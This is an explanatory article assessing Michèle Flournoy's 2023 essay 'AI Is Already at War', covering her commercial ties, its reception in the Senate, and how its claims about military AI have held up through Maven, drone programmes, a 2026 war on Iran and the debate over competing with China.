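# Michèle Flournoy's "AI Is Already at War": its argument and how it has held up

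## What is the essay, who wrote it, and how was it received?

*AI Is Already at War* (2023) is an essay by Michèle Flournoy, who ran policy at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) under President Barack Obama. It describes how the American armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence, and argues that they should adopt it faster and with stronger safeguards. *Foreign Affairs*, the magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations, published the essay online on 24 October 2023 and in print in volume 102, number 6 (2023), pages 56–69.

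OpenAI had released ChatGPT eleven months before the essay came out. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months, and in May the heads of most of the large American labs had signed a warning that AI might threaten human existence. The Pentagon moved in the opposite direction in August, when it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. Six days after the essay appeared, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its exemption for national security systems soon drew complaints in the Senate.

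Flournoy (2023) argues that nobody can stop American AI progress, because the mathematics is available everywhere, the skills have spread and the commercial motive is strong. Trying to stop it, she argues, would help China. She expects the first military to build data and AI into its operations to gain a large and growing advantage, so she wants the Pentagon to move faster. But she warns that if an AI system makes a terrible mistake in battle, soldiers are unlikely to trust it afterwards and lawmakers are likely to suspend or ban it. She therefore considers safeguards necessary for moving fast, even though they also limit the pace.

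### Terms

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for rules it began setting out in February 2020. They require people to use judgment and care when they build and use AI. The department must try to minimise unintended bias, its staff must be able to understand and audit how a system works, and each system needs a defined use, rigorous testing and a way to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Flournoy reports "great consensus" on these rules among defence leaders, but says the work of putting them into practice is still at an early stage.

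Test and evaluation means checking, before and during use, that a system is safe and does what it is meant to do. AI needs more than one round of testing, because a program that reliably finds tanks in pictures of desert may fail over forest. Flournoy sees the greatest risk where people move AI from one situation to another without enough testing. For weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09* requires reliable performance "under realistic conditions", according to an excerpt hosted by Carahsoft, a government software supplier.

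That Pentagon directive also defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes this definition from the January 2023 version, the first major update since 2012. A semi-autonomous weapon may steer itself, but only to a target, or a specific group of targets, that a person has chosen. The drone in Flournoy's opening scene flies itself through a house and films the rooms, but it attacks nothing, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radars on its own, arguably is one, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

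Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that American policy does not require a human to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. Flournoy writes that China may not share America's ethical constraints on fully autonomous weapons. Those constraints require judgment, testing and lawful use, but they do not ban the weapons. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the wording may have changed since.

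### Flournoy's career and commercial ties

Flournoy was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from February 2009 to February 2012. In that job she was the defence secretary's principal adviser on strategy and oversaw military plans and operations, according to the biography in Osher at Dartmouth's *Is AI Leading Us Toward a More Dangerous World Disorder?* (2026). She had co-founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in 2007, and later returned to run it. In 2017 she co-founded WestExec Advisors, a consultancy, with Antony Blinken and other former Obama officials. She was a leading candidate for defence secretary in 2020, before Biden chose Lloyd Austin.

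The essay continues an argument Flournoy had been making for years. In June 2020 she wrote that the United States needed new military technology to deter China and might otherwise stumble into a nuclear confrontation over Taiwan. A CNAS report that November, *Sharpening the U.S. Military Edge*, urged the next administration to prioritize AI, cyber warfare and unmanned systems. The 2023 essay contains much more about safeguards, and it appeared after the public had begun using chatbots.

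Flournoy discloses two interests in the body of the essay. She had been an adviser to Shield AI, which made the drone in the opening scene, and was still advising Rhombus Power, whose software she credits with helping to warn of missile movements. She mentions both companies favourably without giving a source that readers could check. She also mistakenly dates the drill with Shield AI's drone to 2002, though the company was founded in 2015.

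The author note in Foreign Affairs identifies Flournoy as co-founder and managing partner of WestExec and chair of CNAS, but does not describe WestExec's work or clients. The firm keeps its client list private under non-disclosure agreements, though press reports in 2020 named Shield AI as a client. Neither the note nor the essay mentions Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor whose board she joined in 2018 and still sat on in 2026. She reportedly received about $440,000 in her first two years there.

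Foreign Affairs still told readers more about its author's interests than The Atlantic had the year before. In December 2022 The Atlantic ran an article by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who has also worked at WestExec. It proposed "Offset-X", a strategy for restoring American military superiority that centred on rapid adoption of AI. Eli Clifton responded within days in Responsible Statecraft with *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic* (2022). He objected that the magazine had not told readers that Schmidt's venture capital firm invested in military AI, or that Work chaired the board of a company that sold it. The Atlantic did not respond to Clifton's request for comment.

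The worry about bias goes beyond disclosure. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology, wrote in Fortune (2022) that Schmidt's book on AI and the national commission on AI that he had chaired were helping to bring on a new cold war with China, while Schmidt sought defence contracts for firms in which he had a stake. A similar case against Flournoy would start from the essay's recommendations. She wants fewer barriers between technology firms and the Pentagon, and more freedom for officials to move money around, which would tend to benefit companies like those she advises. In 2020 she was also an adviser to Pine Island Capital, a private equity firm, which forecast in a filing that the Pentagon would prioritise rapid advances in AI. When she proposed a new kind of funding authority for digital technology that year, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, criticised her language as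 opaque and as a way around oversight. None of this requires bad faith, since an adviser hears about a company's successes first and in the most detail, and so thinks of them when she needs an example.

One reply is that these ties also give Flournoy knowledge few outsiders have, such as which software US Strategic Command is trying out. Will Knight made a similar point about Schmidt in *Eric Schmidt Is Building the Perfect AI War-Fighting Machine* (2023), writing that he may be unusually well placed to understand what the Pentagon needs, even though his industry ties raise questions. Flournoy also disclosed her ties to the two companies whose products she praised. And several of her proposals would burden vendors, including full transparency about the sources of their training data and strict data protection rules.

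Flournoy's disclosures are enough for a reader to discount the two product stories until somebody else confirms them. They help less with her general case for buying more commercial AI, because nobody outside WestExec can see how many of its clients would gain. This uncertainty is a reason to check her factual claims against other evidence, but not to reject the argument, which she was making in public before 2023 and which people without her interests also make.

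### Reception

The essay's first audiences were friendly. On 30 November 2023 the magazine's podcast carried *How Will Artificial Intelligence Transform the Military?* (2023), an interview by Kate Brannen, the magazine's deputy editor. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt chairs and whose board of advisors includes Flournoy, also recorded an episode that refers to the essay, *A Conversation with Michele Flournoy*. SCSP's chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, asked Flournoy about AI in warfare, Taiwan and what a defence secretary should do.

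Flournoy submitted the essay to lawmakers on 6 December 2023 as her written statement for the ninth "AI Insight Forum", which was on national security. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was holding the forums with three other senators to prepare for legislation. The filed copy omits the magazine's author note but keeps the two disclosures in the text. The list of speakers in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* describes her as chief executive of CNAS, a post she had already left, and doesn't mention WestExec.

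Ten of the 21 invited speakers came from technology and defence companies, an investment firm or the aerospace trade association, including the heads of Palantir and Anduril, the president of Shield AI and the chief executive of Booz Allen. Schmidt also attended. Two speakers came from civil liberties organisations. Attendees told the Washington Examiner that the discussion centred on investing in AI to keep up with China, and on giving companies the funding to compete and reasons to stay in the United States.

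Schumer closed by listing what he took to be the points of consensus, which *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023) records:

- American leadership in AI is a competitive advantage that can strengthen national security.
- Keeping that lead requires robust investment in the defence AI industry, including more money for research, development and procurement.
- China is the only country that can compete with the United States on AI innovation, so no effort to advance AI for national security can ignore it.

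This is close to what Flournoy argues about speed, but the list omits the other half of her argument, about testing and public trust.

Two of the written statements were almost entirely about this. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, objected in *AI Insight Forum* (2023) that Washington was leaving national security out of the rules it was writing for government AI. A 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act, exempted the intelligence agencies entirely and excused the Pentagon from listing its uses of AI. Biden's executive order kept those exclusions and added one for "national security systems", which cover all intelligence activities and classified systems. Draft White House guidance of November 2023 contained similar exclusions. As a result, Patel wrote, the minimum practices meant to make government AI accurate and fair would not apply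 to these systems, and the new chief AI officers would have no authority over them.

Patel's examples came from agencies that watch people inside the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had never tested how often its facial recognition system produced false matches, reasoning that the system generated only leads and so could not misidentify anyone. A search could return up to 50 candidates. Patel asked Congress to apply the general rules to national security systems and to set up independent oversight of their effects on privacy and civil liberties.

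Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union called the arrangement a "two-tiered approach" in *Statement of Patrick Toomey* (2023). He described a Department of Homeland Security system that uses secret rules to judge whether travellers are a threat and can lead to long border detentions, with no public data on whether it works. He would allow exceptions only for particular uses, where national security strictly requires them, and with robust oversight. He also pointed out that the Pentagon's new responsible AI toolkit, released three weeks after Flournoy's essay, was voluntary, which bears directly on how reassuring the consensus she reports is.

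Patel and Toomey were addressing the Senate, and neither statement mentions Flournoy's essay, but they reveal a gap in it. Her safeguards are mostly for the battlefield, where the person at risk is a soldier or a foreign civilian. She also recommends that the intelligence agencies adopt AI faster, but she does not discuss surveillance of Americans or the exemptions already in the 2022 law. Flournoy credits the idea of a military digital corps to Schmidt's commission, the National Security Commission on AI, and Toomey complains that the agencies ignored the same commission's proposals for assessing risks to free expression, equal protection and privacy.

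One search in English and one in Chinese found no direct reply to the essay or full rebuttal of it. Neither search covered academic citations, so scholarly responses may exist. CISAC's *Why the Military Can't Trust AI* is one of several works that make the sceptical case, in its case about the use of large language models in war, but nothing indicates that it was written in answer to Flournoy. She has continued to make her argument, including on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce podcast in November 2025, *Is Innovation the New Battlefield?* (2025). She also made it in August 2026 as the speaker at a Dartmouth session, whose agenda included how to train officers so that humans stay accountable for what AI does in battle.

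## How does it say AI is changing intelligence and combat, and has that happened?

Most of the uses of AI that *AI Is Already at War* describes in the present tense are desk work, such as drawing up budgets, scheduling repairs and searching images. Apart from one small drone, Flournoy's combat examples are things that AI "could" do or that engineers were still developing. Less than three years after the essay appeared, the United States fought a war in which AI helped to choose the targets.

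### Management and maintenance

Flournoy writes that the Air Force was "beginning to use" AI to allocate its money. If its leaders are considering another squadron of F-35 fighters, the software shows them the direct cost and the effects on personnel, bases and aircraft availability. She doesn't name the product, but her description closely fits Rhombus Guardian, which the Air Force developed with Rhombus Power, one of the firms she advised. ExecutiveGov reported that the service intended to field a first version in January 2024, about two months after the essay appeared in print. If this is the tool she meant, the Air Force had not yet fielded it when the essay appeared.

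In her maintenance example, software uses sensor data to predict what work a ship or jet will need and when, so that crews can keep it ready for longer at lower cost. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* still lists better predictive maintenance among its goals for AI.

The Pentagon is now moving budgeting and readiness data into Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for intelligence and operations. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the change in September 2026. The war with Iran had shown that planners needed a better way to compare operations with a 90-day picture of their munitions. Three years after the essay, the Pentagon was still building the combined view of its resources that the F-35 example implies.

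### Intelligence

Flournoy's strongest example is computer vision. Analysts used to watch thousands of hours of video to find and tag a concentration of tanks or a mobile missile. Developers can now train a model to recognize the objects an analyst wants, and it will search the same material in seconds or minutes. The analyst can also ask for an alert whenever a new one appears in a chosen area. The analyst then spends the time saved working out what the find means.

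The Pentagon had been working on this since 2017 under the name Project Maven, which the essay never mentions. The best public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computer vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target in live drone or satellite video, and people confirm or reject the label. The platform puts these detections on one map with radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Maven, recalled that before such tools his people spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

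This part of the essay was accurate when Flournoy wrote it, and the use of AI has grown a great deal since. Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Stanley said in September 2026 that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

The claim about Ukraine is harder to check. Flournoy writes that AI helped analysts predict Russia's invasion months in advance, which let the United States warn the world and deny Vladimir Putin the element of surprise. The warning is well documented. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that in November 2021 American officials privately showed European allies maps and intelligence on how Russia would double its troops around Ukraine and where it would place its artillery, but the report did not credit AI.

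Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus Power, working for an American government client, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty. That dates the forecast to late October 2021, shortly before the private warnings, so it could have informed them. But the timing doesn't show that anyone acted on the forecast, or that analysts who could already see troop movements needed it. One correct forecast is also weak evidence that the software is reliable. To judge the 80 per cent figure, a reader would need to know how often the same software had predicted wars that didn't happen.

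The Ukraine case also shows that correctly predicting an attack doesn't mean correctly predicting how the war will go. Volodymyr Zelensky's administration and French defence intelligence both believed until the last moment that Russia was bluffing or would not dare to invade. According to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War*, experts who did foresee the attack were badly wrong about its course because they misjudged the strength of both armies.

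Flournoy also says that US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, was using Rhombus's software to help warn of movements by nuclear-armed missiles that had often escaped detection. Rhombus told Fortune that it sends alerts to government customers but declined to name them, so this doesn't confirm her account. The best outside testimony for the company comes from Brian Drake, a former director of AI at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said a 2019 operation called Sable Spear could not have been done without AI. Rhombus's software had summarised evidence for possible criminal cases in that operation. His testimony makes the company credible as a contractor but doesn't support the claim about missiles.

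Flournoy's boldest proposal for analysts is a language model of Xi Jinping. The intelligence agencies would feed it every available text and speech by China's leaders, along with secret reports about them. Analysts could ask it when Xi would be willing to use force against Taiwan, or have it map out how a crisis might unfold. She says the model must cite the sources behind its key judgments and must not be prone to hallucinations, which are made-up claims presented confidently as fact. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a similar chatbot, which lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign leaders.

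Her second condition is hard to meet. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a test called HalluLens, on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now more than a year old. But even a model that never invented a fact would learn from Xi's speeches how he talks in public, which is a guide to his decisions only to the extent that he decides the way he talks. Flournoy wants the model because Americans don't yet understand how China's leaders turn policy into action, but they would need that same understanding to judge its answers. Developers can test a tank detector on thousands of pictures with known answers, but there are no past decisions by Xi to invade Taiwan against which to test this model.

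A model like this might still help by suggesting possibilities that a tired analyst had overlooked. Language models already do something similar on a smaller scale. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and work out possible courses of action.

### Combat

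The essay opens with a practice raid on a safehouse, and the self-flying drone in that scene is a real product, Shield AI's Nova quadcopter. Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield*, describes how the company's Hivemind software uses sensor data to model the drone's surroundings and plan a route without remote control. Israeli forces used Nova to explore Hamas's tunnels under Gaza in October 2023, the month the essay came out.

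Flournoy dates the drill to 2002, which is impossible. A date between 2015 and 2018 would fit better than 2022, the obvious correction, because she adds that the drone has "since" been used in real operations, and the company dates Nova's first combat use to 2018, according to Cushman's *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward*. The excerpt from Flournoy's essay on the CNAS website still gave the year as 2002 in November 2026.

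Shield AI has since discontinued Nova. The Pentagon's budget for quadcopters was relatively small, and the company moved on to the V-BAT, a surveillance drone about nine feet tall.

Flournoy suggested that AI could keep sensors, commanders and weapons in contact by rerouting information around damaged or jammed networks. In Ukraine, Shield AI worked instead on building a drone that could operate without contact. The first V-BAT drones it sent there lacked Hivemind and could not cope with Russian jamming, so engineers spent about eight months adding it. In the summer of 2024 the V-BAT passed a two-day test against seven jammers, then flew a 60-mile mission in jammed airspace and found a Russian air defence system, which the Ukrainians later hit. Mathews saw Ukrainian documents confirming both results.

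Flournoy presents drone swarms as still in development. In her examples, one fighter pilot might direct a group of drones to confuse enemy radar, or a submarine commander might send undersea vehicles to look for mines. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told the Senate forum to which she submitted her essay that his company had already launched a swarming product on the V-BAT. In *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum* (2023), he also complained that he could see almost no established Pentagon programmes built on AI and aimed at deterring adversaries. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still judged, in *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), that swarming would probably need further advances in AI, communications or both. That month the Pentagon made a swarm project called Swarm Forge one of its seven AI priorities, as Tom's Hardware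 reported. It then missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

Flournoy sees the main use for cheap drones in a war over Taiwan. China would fight close to home and could mass its forces easily, while the United States would have to send fewer units a long way. Large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could offset some of that disadvantage. They would give China many more targets to shoot at, and an interceptor missile may cost far more than the drone it destroys. She cites Replicator, whose deadline for fielding thousands of drones fell in August 2025.

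The programme missed that target by a wide margin. By the deadline the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, a former defence official said. Officials who defended the programme told MeriTalk that it had also put thousands more on contract. That is some progress, but the promise was to field them. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Responsible Statecraft, some of the chosen systems were unreliable, some were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity, and some were unfinished or only concepts when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command many different drones at once, which Flournoy's swarms depend on.

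In late 2025 the Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved all of Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the group in the 2027 budget, up from $225.9 million the year before. All but $1 billion of this depended on a special spending bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), so the Pentagon could not count on most of the money. It also plans to buy about 60,000 small drones through the separate Drone Dominance Program, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that an Autonomous Warfare Command is due to follow in October 2027.

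Deliveries sped up in 2026. The Pentagon announced in November that it had sent more than 25,000 "autonomous and counter-drone" systems to Central Command that year, for about $782 million. More than nine in ten were defences against drones. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) lists the rest as some 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 vessels that operate on or under the sea. The systems went to the Middle East, where distances are shorter than in the Pacific. One question the Congressional Research Service raised about Replicator is whether drones like these have the range for a war over Taiwan.

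### The war on Iran

The largest test of the essay's claims about combat began on 28 February 2026, when the United States launched an air and missile campaign against Iran. American forces, using Maven throughout, struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day.

When a strike is planned in Maven, computer vision and other models pick out possible targets, and people check the labels. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit a target, comparing the time, distance and fuel each would need. An officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders could generate target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After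 an attack, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

The gain in speed looks large, though its size depends on the comparison. CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry find that the pace that day was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The saving in labour may matter more. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 war that had used more than 2,000 people.

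Flournoy anticipated much of how the Pentagon used AI in Iran. She wrote that computer vision could help commanders make critical decisions much faster than an enemy could respond, giving them a "perhaps even decisive" advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, described the benefit in almost the same terms. But she expected these tools to be tested against China, and the Pentagon used them against a much weaker enemy.

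She gave much less weight to general-purpose commercial models. The only language model in her essay is the imitation of Xi, which the agencies would develop for their analysts. The military instead connected its targeting software to a model that a company had built for the general public. Palantir, the contractor behind Maven, announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Central Command used Claude through Maven in Iran, before a dispute over terms of use pushed Anthropic out. The Pentagon's AI chief has also credited Elon Musk's chatbot Grok with a part in the strikes, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. At the peak, Maven's users used about 20 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model reads or writes) a day, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite'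 for AI*.

Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source familiar with the system told CBS News that it mainly searched and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting. Both accounts could be true, since ranking sites in a summary is already part of choosing targets.

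Language models are harder to test for safety than the older tools. A tank detector does one job and stays the same until somebody retrains it, so testers can measure how often it fails, whereas a language model does many jobs, changes with every new version and writes fluently even when it is wrong. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) also warns that language models are open to hacking and manipulation. Flournoy worried about enemies corrupting data to fool a computer vision tool, which has much narrower uses than a language model.

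Critics of the campaign object that faster targeting doesn't mean better judgment. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, told a newspaper that human approval could become "a mere formality" because people tend to trust what a machine tells them, which psychologists call automation bias. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from RUSI, another British think tank, also warns of giving up human consideration for speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though people could have had longer to decide on each one, since many work at once and planners may have studied some of the sites for years. Still, if staff numbers shrink while target lists grow, people have to check each target faster.

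The Pentagon replies that people remain in charge and that the machines help them avoid mistakes. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Cooper said in a video that DefenseScoop reported on. Stanley argues that people and machines each make errors alone, and that a good team of both would make far fewer. This argument has some merit, because an analyst who no longer spends nearly all day collecting data has more time to think about it, and putting every source on one map may reveal conflicts between them that an analyst would miss on separate screens.

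Whether this happened in Iran depends on how commanders used the time they saved. They could have examined each target more closely or struck more targets, and the published figures count only strikes. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced in the war, and outsiders can't tell whether Stanley is right without error rates.

The war's worst known mistake exposes a weakness in the argument that people will catch AI's errors. On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. AI's part in the strike is unclear, and officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely the cause than new technology. But a person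 can catch a machine's mistake only with information that the machine lacks, and an officer who checked the target against the same outdated map would have approved it.

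## Does competition with China require faster adoption?

Flournoy's case for speed is about China, and it has four steps:

1. Nobody can stop American AI progress, and an attempt to do so would help China.
2. The first military to master the use of data and AI will "reap exponential advances" and gain remarkable advantages over its enemies.
3. China is trying to get there first and may accept fewer ethical limits, particularly on fully autonomous weapons.
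4. The United States must therefore speed up its adoption of responsible AI.

Flournoy thinks America starts from the stronger position, and writes that few people who worry about China's progress would trade it for China's. China's government can set economic priorities and spend as much as it likes on its AI targets. It also encourages the theft of Western technology and tries to recruit Western experts. Under civil-military fusion, its policy of removing barriers between the civilian and military technology sectors, the armed forces can draw on the work of Chinese companies and researchers at will. But America has open markets and politics, venture capital, leading universities, and immigrants who helped found half of Silicon Valley's startups.

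She also expected China to produce nearly twice as many doctoral candidates in science and engineering as the United States by 2025. That resembles a 2021 projection by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of about 77,000 graduates a year in China and 40,000 in the United States. The projection covered every scientific and technical field, so it gives only a rough idea of how many AI specialists each country has.

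### Stopping AI and slowing its military use

Flournoy rejects a pause in developing AI, but her conclusion is about how fast the Pentagon should adopt it, which is a separate decision. The Pentagon could test a model for longer before connecting it to a targeting system while the labs kept developing new ones, or keep installing the models it has even if the labs stopped training stronger ones. So even if nobody can stop AI progress, the Pentagon can still choose its own pace. The argument for faster adoption must rest on the claims about China and first adopters.

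Her reasons for thinking that progress can't be stopped are also stronger for AI in general than for the most capable models. Training a frontier model from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026). Few companies can afford that, and a government can find and regulate them.

Copying is harder to prevent. In a technique called distillation, developers train a cheap model on the answers of a stronger one, without access to its inner workings. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment in which researchers spent about $600 to reproduce much of a leading model's ability to follow instructions. A pause confined to America would deprive Chinese developers of new American models to copy, but it would also give them time to catch up.

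Since 2023, the debate over a pause has spread to the AI companies themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

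Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation in November. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that goes further. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, but Congress has not passed it. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

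Flournoy's claim that stopping is impossible therefore looks weaker than it did in 2023, because some of the people with the most to gain from AI now want the government to be able to halt risky training. But Amodei's main measures apply to labs, so someone could support them and still agree with Flournoy about the Pentagon. Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Iran months before Amodei called for a slowdown, which shows that the two positions can coexist.

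### The first-adopter claim

Flournoy writes that AI has created "another kind of Moore's law" in national security, referring to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. She expects that the first military to adopt AI at scale will make faster decisions with better information, keep its networks running under attack and control swarms of drones. She supports this with neither a measured rate of improvement nor a past case in which the first adopter of a technology kept pulling further ahead.

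Exponential growth alone wouldn't produce the result she describes. Suppose AI doubled a military's effectiveness every two years, and a rival followed the same path two years behind. The absolute gap would grow, but the leader would always be twice as effective as the follower. For that ratio to grow, early gains would have to make later gains come faster. Moore's law doesn't have this effect, since anyone who could buy the new chips got the benefit.

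Data might supply one, because a military that uses AI every day collects records of what worked, which its developers can use to improve the software. But the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that war provides the right kind of data. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he describes AI as automated prediction, which fills in missing information from past examples. It works well when there is plenty of data and people agree on what they want. A ride-hailing company has plenty of data from earlier trips and a clear goal. Wars are rare and unlike one another, enemies try to deceive, and officials in the same government often disagree about its aims.

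Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that favour machine learning, listed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds it a poor fit for nearly all of them. One condition is that the pattern the software learns should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, as Flournoy expects, that condition will be harder to meet. Lindsay expects AI to do best in routine work governed by rules, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis.

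Most of what Flournoy described as already happening fits his prediction. The targeting in Iran fits less well, because it was fast and took place in a real war. But recognising radar stations and missile batteries is a repetitive task with many examples to learn from, so it is the kind of combat work he would expect to be easiest to automate. Models have also become much better since 2023 at long chains of reasoning, which he had listed as another weakness, although there is still no war between the United States and China for them to learn from.

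Research on how military technologies spread gives Flournoy more support, though not for the word "first". In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that an innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or armed forces must reorganise to use it. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies worked out how to fight with them on a large scale. In 2018 Horowitz applied the idea to AI. He expected early leads to be short where the technology was commercial and easy to copy, and longer where its uses were purely military.

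Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, raise a country's power as they spread through its industries, which takes decades. The countries that gain most have enough ordinary engineers to put the technology to work, and they need not have invented it. Ding and Allan Dafoe found a similar delay in the military effects of electricity in *Engines of Power* (2023). If AI follows that pattern, the skills of the American workforce will matter more than whether the Pentagon adopts AI a year sooner.

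The best reply for Flournoy is that by the first adopter she means the military that "masters organizing, incorporating, and institutionalizing" AI, not the one that invents it. That mastery is close to what Horowitz considers hard to copy. Her case may be stronger now that the models are more alike. Elbaum reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a public leaderboard, fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. When both sides have similar models, the advantage goes to whoever integrates and tests them better. A lead also need not be exponential or permanent to be dangerous. China could attack Taiwan during a two-year lead, even if America was likely to catch up later.

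This reply is a good reason to learn quickly how to use AI well, which takes experiments, training and testing. But it doesn't show that the first military to field AI widely will keep its lead, and nobody has yet produced evidence that it will.

### Racing without an arms race

Paul Scharre, of CNAS, the think tank Flournoy co-founded, accepts that early adopters of AI will probably gain a good deal, but he denies that there is an arms race. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses a 1979 definition, under which rivals in an arms race raise their military spending by more than 10 per cent a year, against a historical norm of 4 to 5 per cent. The United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, and called the contest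 an "adoption competition".

That share could soon rise if Congress grants the Pentagon's 2027 request for autonomous warfare. Worldwide, military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, according to an estimate in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. These figures are still small compared with total defence budgets, which the 1979 definition measures.

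Scharre's larger worry doesn't depend on the label. He describes a security dilemma, in which each country makes its rival less safe by trying to make itself safer, so the rival responds and both may end up worse off. Flournoy's argument has this problem, because a Chinese strategist who believed that the first adopter would gain a lasting advantage, and who saw the Pentagon speeding up, would also conclude that China must hurry.

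Scharre sees two dangers in such a competition. The first is that war becomes too fast for people to control. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how America should respond if its competitors used machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. The second is that militaries skip tests to field a system sooner. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people.

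The Pentagon can be too slow, as Flournoy complains, and still rush the stages where rushing is most dangerous. Scharre's example is the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight and still took 25 years to get from concept to operational deployment.

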